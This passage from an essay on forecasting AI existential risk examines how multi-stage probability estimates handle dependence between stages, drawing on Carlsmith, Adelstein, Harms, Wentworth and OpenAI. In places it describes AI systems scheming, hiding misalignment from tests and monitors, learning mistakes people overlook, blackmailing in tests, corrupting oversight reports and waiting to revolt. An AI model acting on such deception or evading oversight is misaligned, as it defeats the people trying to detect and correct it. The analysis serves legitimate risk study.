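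On a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. By comparison, an overall risk of 1% and an 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's argument become feasible imply a risk of about 1.3% if they do. The 6% covers 130 more years and every route to catastrophe, so splitting the argument into stages may not explain the difference. It probably also applies to stronger AI, since the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance, half their figure for Carlsmith's systems.

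Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### Correlation between reviewers

An analysis on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, looked for dependence among the first group's estimates. It converted each probability to log odds, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for each of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises. Thirteen of the correlations were positive, so reviewers who worried more about one premise tended to worry more about the others. If each correlation had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the probability of 13 or more positive correlations would have been 0.4%.

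The author gave several reasons to distrust that figure. The 15 correlations are not independent, because each premise appears in five of them. The author also left out one reviewer, and wondered whether the calculation would have gone into the post if the result had been the opposite. Soares had given only two combined probabilities for the last five premises, so the author split them into equal parts, which gave Soares a high probability for each of those premises and raised the correlations.

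The philosopher David Thorstad had a similar effect at the low end, with estimates of 0.1% for difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Without Thorstad, Soares and Carlsmith, nine reviewers remain. Among them, the correlation between difficulty and disempowerment is still about 0.7, but damage has almost no correlation with either. Nine people are too few to settle anything, but the author had singled out difficulty and disempowerment as a pair, suggesting that people who expect sudden jumps in AI capability will worry about both.

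Correlation between people's estimates doesn't show that any one of them failed to condition. In the example with early visibility, a forecaster who is certain that failures will be visible would give 20% for alignment failing and 20% for nobody correcting the failure. One who is certain that they won't be visible would give 60% and 80%. Both estimates are higher for the second forecaster, but both forecasters have conditioned perfectly, because an alignment failure wouldn't change what either believes about visibility. Conversely, if everyone in a room were unsure about visibility and wrote 40% and 50%, their answers would show no correlation, even though all of them had failed to condition.

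The disagreement does matter to a forecaster who is unsure whom to believe. The LessWrong author compares such a forecaster to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. After those losses, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even without knowing why the market was right about the others. Likewise, a forecaster who imagines that a premise they doubted has come true should give more weight to the people who expected it.

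Suppose a forecaster thinks Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's views of the world are equally likely to be right. Their average answers are 45% for difficulty, 70% for damage and 62.5% for disempowerment, which multiply to 20%. The correct joint probability is the average of their two products, 2% and 64%, which is 33%. If the difficulty and damage premises both prove true, Kokotajlo's view becomes nine times as likely as Garfinkel's, and the forecaster should put disempowerment at nearly 90%.

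Comparing a person's multiplied total with the total that person actually believes gives better evidence about individuals. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and in a comment on the reviews he attributed such a difference to the multiple stage fallacy. Garfinkel, also commenting on the reviews, wrote that his own product, 0.4%, surprised him. He would have predicted closer to a couple of percent, and he was sympathetic to the idea that the long chain of premises had biased his estimate downwards. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also suspected that the framing might lead people to give lower estimates when they consider how to avoid catastrophe than when they consider how to reach a state in which it is extremely unlikely.

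Both gaps are in the direction that weak conditioning would produce, but we can't tell from them which number is wrong. A direct estimate can also be wrong, and Kokotajlo's may include routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

### A simulation with independent premises

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, posting online as Froolow, built a simulation out of this kind of disagreement. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in AI risk. The questions adapted Carlsmith's premises by dropping the deadline and separating AI that escapes control from AI that people misuse on purpose. Self-described experts differed from the other respondents mainly about correction. They gave people about a one in four chance of being able to stop a misbehaving AI, while the others gave roughly even odds.

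The simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, because one low answer is enough to make the product small and no answer can exceed 100% to offset it. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

The simulation drew each answer independently. One run could combine a pessimist's answer about alignment with an optimist's answer about containment, so the simulation lost any tendency for the same person to be hopeful or gloomy about both. Bates acknowledged that the method fails if the premises are strongly correlated, but defended it by arguing that the survey showed only limited correlation, mostly involving the alignment question, and that merging some of the premises did not change the main pattern.

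One commenter objected with an example in which two equally credible experts estimate six stages, one giving each stage 10% and the other 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking one expert's answer at random for each stage gives an average below 3%, but this treats each expert as right about an arbitrary selection of the stages. The commenter thought it more likely that one of them has a better picture of the world and is closer to the truth at every stage. Bates replied that a low figure was still the better summary, because the ordinary average barely reflects how extreme the first expert's view is.

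Another commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own answers together and comparing the results with the simulation. If the answers were uncorrelated, the two should roughly match. Bates did the calculation and got an ordinary average of 17.3%, compared with 9.6% in the simulation.

The gap is the covariance from the two-premise example, this time across people and six premises, though part of it arises because some respondents skipped questions. Independent draws give, on average, the product of the average responses to each question, which Bates found to be 9.7%. Bates accepted that assuming independence might have cut the result by about half, but considered this tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of the claim that many combinations of answers imply a low risk, but it does little to justify a particular estimate, which Bates's contest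 entry was supposed to provide.

The further drop from 9.6% to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of the odds, not from dependence. This average gives more weight to very small probabilities than the ordinary average does, and some forecasters favour it for combining expert opinions. A third commenter described a game in which the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. A player should bet as if the chance were 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Bates had only a weak preference for this average and thought the spread of results mattered more than any single figure.

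The commenter who proposed the test also said that scrambling people's answers is reasonable if the correlation between them mainly reflects errors of reasoning, such as a general gloominess that affects every answer. If the correlation reflects the structure of the problem, as when a respondent expects AI systems to hide their failures, the commenter thought each person's answers should be kept together.

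## A five-stage estimate of 2.6% and the charge that it counts evidence twice

One person's estimate can also leave out the dependence between stages, even when that person has said that every number is conditional. In early 2026, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Adelstein had made this mistake by counting some of his reasons for hope more than once.

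Adelstein gave the estimate in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) with anything like present methods, everyone will die, partly because people could not learn to control it by trial and error. The review was online by 20 January 2026, when Adelstein revised one of its numbers. Harms's reply, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, followed within three weeks.

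### Five ways to survive

Adelstein lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe, any one of which would be enough.

| Stage | Chance that it saves us | Chance that it fails | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not building: nobody makes superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Default alignment: present methods turn out to be enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Further methods: researchers solve alignment another way | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
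| Near-misses: AI does something alarming and people shut it down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Inability: AI can't disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The top three rows make up the alignment premise, which Adelstein in effect puts at 8.1%. The bottom two make up the correction premise, at 32%.

Adelstein's hope for alignment by default rests mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the original model for answers that the second model scores highly. Adelstein thinks this has produced friendly systems so far, and that developers can penalise any move towards harming people. If RLHF stops working, he expects researchers to find something better. If they don't, he expects a system to try something drastic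 before it is strong enough to win, which would frighten people into a ban. Finally, he thinks there may be no cheap technology that could kill everyone, or AI may be unable to develop one in secret.

He originally gave inability 30%, which made the total 2.3%. He lowered it to 20% after learning that an advanced AI could probably run on a personal computer instead of in a data centre. Such a system would also be harder to find and shut down, which affects the near-miss stage, but he left that number at 60%. He may therefore have applied the evidence to only one of the two stages it affects, which is the opposite of double counting. Elsewhere in the review, he describes the odds at the near-miss stage as roughly a coin flip, and lowering that figure to 50% would have raised the total to 3.2%.

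### The charge against the alignment stages

The 70% estimate for further methods applies only if default alignment has already failed, so hopes that depend on the default methods should count for little. One of Adelstein's nine reasons for optimism about further methods is that developers can direct a system's drives through reinforcement learning. Harms objects that this is what has already failed in this scenario. He sees the same problem in two other reasons: that training can make a system averse to harming people, and that training it in many environments will help its friendliness carry over to new ones.

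Several of the remaining reasons involve catching a scheming system. Harms points out that noticing a scheme does not align the system. More training might remove the scheme or, as Carlsmith also warned, only hide it. Noticing could still save humanity by persuading people not to build superintelligence or to shut down what they have built, but Adelstein has already given that hope a probability in the not-building and near-miss stages.

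Harms would merge the two alignment stages and assign the combined stage a 91% chance of success. This leaves the total unchanged, because the chance that both stages fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. But a forecaster would now have to claim 91% confidence that some method will align these systems, which sounds less moderate than two separate estimates of 70%. As Harms notes, researchers would also have to find the method in time, and developers would have to use it in every system that matters, even if it put them at a competitive disadvantage.

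He had expected Adelstein to defend the second 70% by arguing that many clever people are working on alignment and that there is reason for optimism, although nobody can know what they will invent. That argument would have been stronger, since the failure of today's methods would be weaker evidence against methods that don't exist yet. The failure would still be some evidence against them, because it would show that alignment is harder than Adelstein had thought.

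A commenter suggested that Adelstein had used "RLHF" as shorthand for present alignment methods in general, and Harms later conceded the point after confirming it with Adelstein. The concession weakens Harms's case against default alignment, much of which concerned the particular faults of RLHF, such as its tendency to reward flattery. But it strengthens the charge of double counting, because a broader "default" leaves fewer methods to try once default alignment has failed.

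### Which reasons survive the condition

Adelstein anticipated being accused of the multiple stage fallacy and replied that he was explicitly conditioning each number on the failure of the other stages. He contrasted his estimate with Silver's, in which a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest. If default alignment fails, he said, alignment by other means still seems reasonably likely. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying probabilities when an argument depends on many things being true.

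If the numbers really are conditional, Adelstein is right to multiply them. The same reasoning applies to another calculation in his review, that someone who gives each of five stages a 90% chance of going wrong should put the chance that they all do at only 59%. A reader objected that errors in the five predictions would probably be correlated. Correlation would make 59% too low if the person had judged each stage separately, but not if each 90% already assumed the earlier stages had gone wrong.

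Harms replies that calling a number conditional does not guarantee that it is. In the Doom Debates episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), host Liron Shapira also pressed Adelstein on the fallacy and kept his own estimate of 50%. Neither can see how far Adelstein adjusted his numbers, so the best available test is to ask how strong each of his nine reasons for hope about further methods remains once default alignment has failed.

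| Reason for hope | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning can direct a system's drives | Little, because it has just failed to do so |
| Training in many environments makes friendliness carry over | Little, unless developers go far beyond normal training |
| Training can make a system cautious, unambitious and averse to harm | Some, because the aim is different, though the method is similar |
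| Repeated trials, inspection of a model's internals, staged temptations, reading its reasoning, and lie detectors (five reasons) | Much of their value for finding problems, if they still work, but something else has to fix what they find |
| AI can help with alignment research | It depends on whether weaker systems are still trustworthy |

Harms is a little too dismissive of the tools for finding problems. A medical test doesn't cure anyone, but researchers comparing ten treatments need to know which worked. Similarly, good tests could make a new alignment method much more likely to succeed. Adelstein also sees the danger of training a system against its own tests. He wants developers to avoid rewarding or punishing the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so that the model has no incentive to disguise it. This would keep the test informative, but developers would still need another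 way to correct the system.

Some hope for unambitious systems also remains. Harms's own research is about building systems that have limited aims and don't seek power. He thinks nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and that companies will push for agents that are as effective as possible, which could make those agents more ambitious.

Help from AI is harder to judge. Adelstein suggests that AI may become useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous, and that people could check its work. Harms thinks no existing system is aligned and that today's models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. He also doubts that partial checking is enough, since someone who understands 90% of a proof still doesn't know whether it is valid. How much AI can help depends largely on when default alignment fails. Researchers could still rely on weaker systems if it fails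 only in superintelligent ones, but if the weaker systems are already misaligned and hiding it, their help is suspect, like that of the AI overseers in Grossi's argument.

The most widely shared hope in the review is that people will be able to see what AI is thinking. Adelstein cites the friendly reasoning of current models as evidence for default alignment, and he lists reading their reasoning as a tool for finding a better method. In one of his possible near-misses, researchers look inside a model and discover that it is trying to kill everyone. These are different uses, and a forecaster could count all three. But if default alignment failed even though the reasoning had looked friendly, either the reasoning was misleading or the systems changed as they became more capable. If the reasoning was misleading, people should expect less from such tools at the later stages.

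A failure of default alignment should change Adelstein's views more than Harms's. Harms already expects it, so it would hardly change his mind. Adelstein thinks default alignment will probably work, partly because of how current models behave. If it failed, that would suggest he had trusted that behaviour too much, and his next two estimates should account for this.

### The near-miss stage

Adelstein would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to destroying the world with nothing in between. He expects a disaster larger than Chernobyl first, and thinks people would then shut AI down. He thinks smaller incidents, such as tests in which models resorted to blackmail, may change little. When Harms asked him for the smallest event that might be enough, he suggested the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise.

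Chernobyl supports his argument less than he thinks. Harms points out that countries did not close all their nuclear plants and are still building new ones. Harms thinks that after an AI disaster, governments would more likely close civilian projects and put huge resources into their own, racing one another for military advantage, so a warning could make the danger worse.

Harms also accuses Adelstein of inconsistency, for treating the AI as strong enough to count as superintelligence but weak enough for people to catch. If people catch a weaker system and never build superintelligence, the success belongs to the not-building stage, where Adelstein already mentions a possible global ban. This objection is only partly fair, because Harms had earlier paraphrased that stage as never reaching AI that could plausibly decide to seize power, and Adelstein had accepted the paraphrase. An AI can decide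 to seize power and fail, so a near-miss can come after that stage. But to avoid counting the same ban twice, Adelstein would have to include in the not-building stage only bans that arrive before any such system exists.

Harms then breaks the near-miss stage into five requirements. The AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, far below Adelstein's estimate of 60%. Using 33% would raise Adelstein's total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

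This calculation has the same weakness that Harms criticises in Adelstein's. If an AI frightened rival governments into fighting it together, they would also find it much easier to agree on a lasting ban, so the later requirements should be more likely to be met once the earlier ones are. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that survival needs only one safeguard to work. That is true of the five stages together, but a single safeguard can still need several things to go right.

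As with Carlsmith's later premises, how hopeful we should be here depends on why the earlier safeguards failed. If researchers found the misalignment but couldn't fix it, they would have strong evidence to show governments, and the case for a shutdown would be better than it looked at the start. If their tools missed it, two of Adelstein's possible near-misses become unlikely, namely the discovery inside a model and the takeover attempt in a staged test. The remaining hope would be that the AI acts openly before it is strong enough to win.

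The same question arises for inability. One of Adelstein's reasons is that an AI might need to run experiments it couldn't hide. But by this stage people have already missed the warnings or failed to act on them, so Harms asks why it would matter if the AI ran its experiments in front of them. Adelstein's other reason, that there may be no cheap way to kill everyone, still holds because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

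### What dependence would do to the total

Suppose, for example, that Adelstein's chances of failure for default alignment, further methods and near-misses are averages over two equally likely worlds. Only one of these worlds has tools that reveal misalignment while people can still act on it.

| | Tools reveal misalignment | Tools don't reveal it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default alignment fails | 10% | 50% | 30% |
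| Further methods fail | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Near-misses don't lead to a shutdown | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| All three fail | 0.2% | 15% | 7.6% |

Multiplying the average probabilities of the three failures gives a 3.6% chance that all three happen, but the true figure is 7.6%. Multiplying each figure by the 90% chance that superintelligence is built and the 80% chance that it would be able to win gives totals of 2.6% and 5.5%, respectively.

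The probability that the tools work starts at 50%, then falls to 17% if default alignment fails and to 4% if further methods also fail. A forecaster who took this into account would lower the chance of success from 70% to 57% for further methods and from 60% to 42% for a shutdown. The merged chance that alignment works would fall from 91% to 87%.

If Adelstein's numbers are already conditional, as he says, the 2.6% needs no correction. Readers can't measure how much he adjusted them, just as they can't measure Carlsmith's adjustment. At least two of his nine reasons become much weaker, which suggests that his adjustment was too small for further methods. But the reasons don't show that the error was as large as in the example. If the two worlds differed by only 20 percentage points at each stage, with the same averages, the total would be 3.3%.

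Even the strongest possible dependence among these three stages could not raise Adelstein's total above 22% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8). Yudkowsky and Soares regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The disagreement comes mainly from the chance of alignment by default, which Adelstein puts at 70% and, by his account, they put at about 0%.

The correction matters more for Harms's standard, which is that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, assuming that someone builds superintelligence, is either overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's estimate on that assumption is 2.9%. In the invented example it rises to 6.1%, which would meet the standard without any change in how hard Adelstein thinks alignment is on average.

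### How the choice of stages affects the answer

Adelstein also defends a low total by pointing out that someone who finds all these questions too hard might put 50% on each of the five stages, which would give 1 in 32, or 3.1%. He makes a similar point about the outside view, an estimate based on general considerations instead of the details of the case. If a forecaster is uncertain about every step in a long argument, the conclusion will look improbable.

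Harms shows how such reasoning can produce almost any answer. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a forecaster with no particular knowledge of 2093 gives survival that year a reasonable-sounding 99%. Using the same estimate for every year produces a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

The same thing happens with Adelstein's stages. If a forecaster who puts 50% on everything merges the two alignment stages, four remain and the total doubles to 6.25%. Harms prefers two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, things might turn out fine. At 50% each, the total is 25%. A forecaster can avoid this by giving consistent answers. Someone who gives alignment as a whole a 50% chance of failing should give each of its two stages about a 71% chance, if the two conditional chances are equal.

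With four stages, the total matches the one Cappelen and colleagues reached with their four layers of protection. They also begin by assuming catastrophe and look for ways to escape it. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on their paper, describes this as a reversal of the usual debate, which starts from humanity's survival and asks what might end it. Starting from catastrophe makes it natural to keep adding ways to survive, each of which lowers the total. Adelstein considered adding a number for reasons he hadn't thought of, but decided against it.

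Cappelen and colleagues' layers avoid some of Adelstein's difficulties. They put all of alignment in one layer, so reinforcement learning can't count once as the default and again as a further method. Their ban comes before AI becomes extremely powerful, which removes most of the doubt about where it belongs. However, tools for finding misalignment can still support both alignment and oversight, and Grossi's correction applies to that overlap. Like Adelstein's two 70% figures, their four equal figures don't show how far anyone lowered the later ones after supposing that the earlier layers had failed.

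The period an estimate covers can also connect its stages. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they are considering alignment failure over thousands of years. Adelstein told Harms that his not-building stage had no deadline before "the very distant future". Over such a long period, a thirty-year shutdown only delays the danger unless people use the delay well. In the version of the near-miss stage that Adelstein accepted, the ban slows development until researchers solve alignment. His 60% therefore depends on researchers succeeding at a task they have just failed. That is reasonable if they failed because they ran out of time, but much less so if the problem was too hard.

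## Iterative deployment as a reason for hope about both premises

Many of the forecasters discussed so far hope that people will have time to learn from their mistakes. *Iterative deployment* is meant to provide that time. A developer releases successive AI systems in small steps and fixes the problems that appear in use. Supporters expect this to reduce alignment failures and leave society better prepared for any that still occur.

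Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people will notice the problems, won't simply carry on despite them, and will have time to find solutions. Carlsmith found this argument too optimistic.

People could do these three things before or after a dangerous system goes into use. If a developer notices a weak system deceiving its users, holds back the next model and finds a fix, the argument bears on the alignment premise. If a dangerous system is already in use and seeking power, the argument bears on the correction premise. Somebody has to notice what the system is doing, its users have to stop relying on it, and engineers or governments have to find a way to contain it. Such a system has got past its developers, so at least one of Garfinkel's three expectations has proved wrong.

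### OpenAI's case

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a policy of iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it says it once expected AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

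OpenAI expects iterative deployment to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and bring people the benefits of AI. Better understanding bears mainly on the alignment premise, and time to adapt bears mainly on the correction premise.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputed the company's account of its past. Brundage, who helped plan the release of GPT-2, pointed out that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, which he considered to be iterative deployment already. If he is right, small steps and unusual caution go together, and how much a developer learns from each step depends partly on how long it waits before the next.

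OpenAI doesn't claim that iterative deployment will always work, and it warns against assuming "alignment by default", because lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. If a model became too risky for general release, the company might test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI had already said it would significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

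By 2026, much of the iteration was happening before public release. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that internal use of a new model exposed failures its existing tests had missed, which it considers further support for iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

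Developers can learn as much from a failure inside the company as from one outside it, and with less danger to the public, but governments and other companies learn only what the developer tells them about it. A forecaster can therefore count internal testing as a reason for hope about alignment, but should give it less weight as evidence that society is getting practice at responding to failures.

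### The first attempt that matters

In the book that Adelstein reviewed, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that small steps can't remove the central difficulty. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", they write. People can study and repair systems that are too weak to take over. But if a system is strong enough to take over and has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to try again.

The philosopher Will MacAskill replied in a 2025 review, quoted at length in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum discussion of the book. ("FOOM" is a nickname for an AI improving itself extremely fast.) MacAskill thinks sudden, very large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. He accepts that AI could go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years, but this is much slower than the days or seconds Yudkowsky had once considered.

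MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, when AI is roughly as capable as people but not yet vastly more so. Researchers could then use large amounts of AI labour and would have a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems would be like. They would align a system slightly weaker than AGI, then work with it to align AGI, then work with both to align something stronger, so people wouldn't have to align a superintelligence by themselves.

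He also cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often treats the two claims as the same.

Clara Collier went further in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for the magazine Asterisk. She argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He agrees that a long period with weaker systems would help, as long as it doesn't make people falsely confident. But he thinks it would let people learn from failures on related and probably easier problems, without giving them a second attempt at the real one. He compares this to deflecting an asteroid that was spotted late.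 Engineers can apply much of what they learned from earlier space missions, but they still get only one chance to deflect it.

Harms and Christiano are closer than this exchange suggests, since both accept that there is one critical try and that people can learn before it. They disagree about how much of that learning will carry over. Harms thinks, though he considers it uncertain, that weaker systems may not scheme because scheming wouldn't get them anything, so the first dangerous system could also be the first to put much effort into it. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, points out in the same discussion that if progress is gradual, the book's argument depends on there being important problems that people would not have found in weaker models even by looking harder.

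Learning before the critical try makes alignment failure less likely, but it does much less for societal correction if the system that fails is already strong enough to win. Gradual progress helps with correction mainly by making it more likely that the first system to seek power is too weak to succeed, which requires the system to act too early. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a possible future in which thousands of AI systems wait until a revolt would work. In that future, even very slow progress might not produce a failed attempt.

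The pace of progress also affects the two premises differently. Harms notes that continuous progress need not be slow. If the dangerous period lasted a year, developers could run many rounds of tests, but legislatures might not pass a single law.

### Failures that iteration does not reveal

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth notes that trial and error works in most technical fields. People try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. He argues that if this works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds in which trial and error fails.

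Wentworth used this to argue about which research to prioritise, but it is also an argument about conditioning. Iteration removes failures that people can see and fix, so if alignment has failed anyway, the failure is probably one that people couldn't see or couldn't fix. Governments and the public also rely on seeing what has gone wrong, so a failure that developers couldn't see is likely to be hard for society to correct.

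A sudden jump in capability or a deceptive system could defeat trial and error, but Wentworth thinks more ordinary causes of failure are at least as robust. One is an incentive to hide problems. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make some real improvements but also make the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect, because it rewards a model for behaviour that looks good to the people judging it. Even a weak model with no intention to deceive could learn to make mistakes that people tend to overlook.

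Another cause is not knowing what to look for. In one of his examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. Every test of the generator would go well, but the person publishes the plans without asking whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb.

Feedback can also take too long. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did. People discovered it only after decades of widespread use. Hidden failures can therefore sometimes be corrected, but a power-seeking AI might try to keep its failures hidden.

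Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity is still here. He replies that wiping out humanity was very hard with twentieth-century abilities. His reply is a fair warning against relying on past recoveries, which involved less powerful technology. It also means that hidden problems in weak systems are usually survivable, and people will discover some of them while there is still time to learn from them.

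His last cause, which he takes from Christiano, affects correction most directly. Trial and error is good at improving things people can measure quickly, such as the number of reported crimes, but much worse at improving what they actually care about, such as the number of crimes. Christiano imagines AI getting steadily better at satisfying such measures, until police forces create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, and the reports that are supposed to alert the authorities would be corrupted too.

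### The arithmetic of visible and hidden failures

The numbers in this example are invented to show how much this can change an estimate. Suppose visible-type failures, which testing or ordinary use can reveal, have a probability of 30%, and 10% of them go uncorrected. Hidden-type failures have a probability of 10%, and 80% go uncorrected. The two types never occur together. Iteration then removes four fifths of the visible-type failures and none of the hidden-type ones.

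| | Chance of failure | Chance that a failure goes uncorrected | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible type, without iteration | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Hidden type, without iteration | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| **Both types, without iteration** | **40%** | **27.5%** | **11%** |
| Visible type, with iteration | 6% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Hidden type, with iteration | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| **Both types, with iteration** | **16%** | **54%** | **8.6%** |

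Iteration cuts the chance of failure from 40% to 16%, but the total risk only from 11% to 8.6%, because the failures it prevents are mostly ones that society would have corrected anyway. The share of failures that are hidden rises from a quarter to five eighths, so the chance that a failure goes uncorrected rises from 27.5% to about 54%, even though society is no worse at correcting either hidden or visible failures.

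A forecaster who lowered the chance of failure to 16% and kept the old 27.5% would get a total of 4.4%, about half the true figure. Another forecaster might also halve the 27.5%, reasoning that iteration gives society time to adapt. That produces 2.2%, about a quarter of the true figure, and clearly counts the same optimism twice. Keeping the 27.5% would be correct only if iteration removed the same share of both types of failure. If it removed four fifths of the hidden failures as well, the total risk really would be 2.2%.

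This calculation assumes that people find problems and repair them. A record with no visible problems is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that, of 100 possible futures before any iteration, 60 have no failure coming, 30 have a visible type of failure coming, and 10 have a hidden one. Tests find nothing wrong in the 60 safe futures, the 10 hidden ones, and 6 of the 30 visible ones. That leaves 76 futures with a clean record, of which 16 are heading for failure. The chance of failure has fallen from 40% to 21%, but the chance of uncorrected failure has risen slightly, from 11% to 11.3% (8.6 of the 76), because the clean record rules out only futures in which people would probably have noticed and corrected the problem.

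Repairs can also do harm if they only hide the problem, which is why Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible". In the example, iteration repairs visible-type failures in 24 of every 100 futures. If 3 of those 24 repairs only turned a visible failure into a hidden one, the total risk would return to 11%, erasing the whole benefit of iteration. If 6 did, the risk would rise to 13.4%.

### When iteration helps with both premises

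The result depends on assuming that iteration neither reveals hidden failures nor makes society better at correcting them. Supporters of iteration can reasonably challenge both assumptions.

Whether a failure stays hidden depends on how hard people look. OpenAI says it looks for ways to study dangerous behaviours in secure environments with restricted capabilities when it can't observe them in the real world. It has also found that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's work. Each deployment gives researchers new material for such methods. If these methods work, some hidden failures become visible, and developers can then fix most of them.

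MacAskill's hope for AI labour also applies here, since AI could search for problems that people don't know to look for. Wentworth doubts that people could always use its advice. He imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone, a process that looks no more dangerous than a ritual. One AI could warn the lord that the powder will explode, while another assures him that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and testing the powder means mixing explosives at the direction of an AI he has no reason to trust. Unless people can easily check an AI's advice, that advice has the same weakness as the AI overseers in Grossi's argument.

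Some optimists also think failures will come in degrees. One participant in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* compares alignment to car safety, which engineers improve every year without ever solving it completely. Another replies that some engineering failures are all or nothing, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened because cold rubber seals failed to hold back hot gas. If misalignment is more like car safety, slightly misaligned systems should cause small harms that people can notice, and hidden misalignment will be rare. If it is more like the seals, a system could appear to work well until it first encounters conditions that test it properly.

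Iteration could also improve society's response to failures that nobody foresaw. Experience with weaker systems might lead governments to hire people who understand AI, set up channels for reporting incidents, and give somebody the authority to shut a system down. Some of these preparations would help even if nobody understood the fault. OpenAI wants reliable ways for people to intervene and deactivate AI systems, including those running on personal devices or in networks of interacting agents. Being able to shut down any system would help more against a hidden failure than a rule banning the behaviour behind the last incident, provided that somebody realises in time that a shutdown is needed.

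The next table adds these possibilities to the example. Every row starts from the version in which iteration removes four fifths of the visible-type failures.

| What else iteration does | Chance of failure | Chance that a failure goes uncorrected | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 54% | 8.6% |
| Makes half of the hidden failures visible, so that developers fix four fifths of those too | 12% | 39% | 4.7% |
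| Helps society, so that 40% of hidden failures go uncorrected instead of 80% | 16% | 29% | 4.6% |
| Both of these | 12% | 22.5% | 2.7% |
| Hides one in eight of the failures it seems to repair | 19% | 58% | 11% |

Either better detection or better institutions would cut the total risk to less than half of the original 11%. With the figures assumed here, the chance that a failure goes uncorrected falls below the original 27.5% only if iteration provides both. Better institutions alone would be enough if they brought the share of hidden failures that go uncorrected below 38%. In either case, a forecaster would be right to use iterative deployment to lower both the chance of a failure and the chance that it goes uncorrected, because iteration would have improved society's response to the failures that remain.

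These benefits partly conflict. A failure that a developer quietly finds and fixes makes the next system safer, but it doesn't prompt governments to prepare for worse ones. As developers catch more of the problems the public would have noticed, political support for stronger safeguards may weaken. Developers could reduce this conflict by publishing their failures, including those that happened only inside the company.

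## The failures and responses of 2026 as evidence

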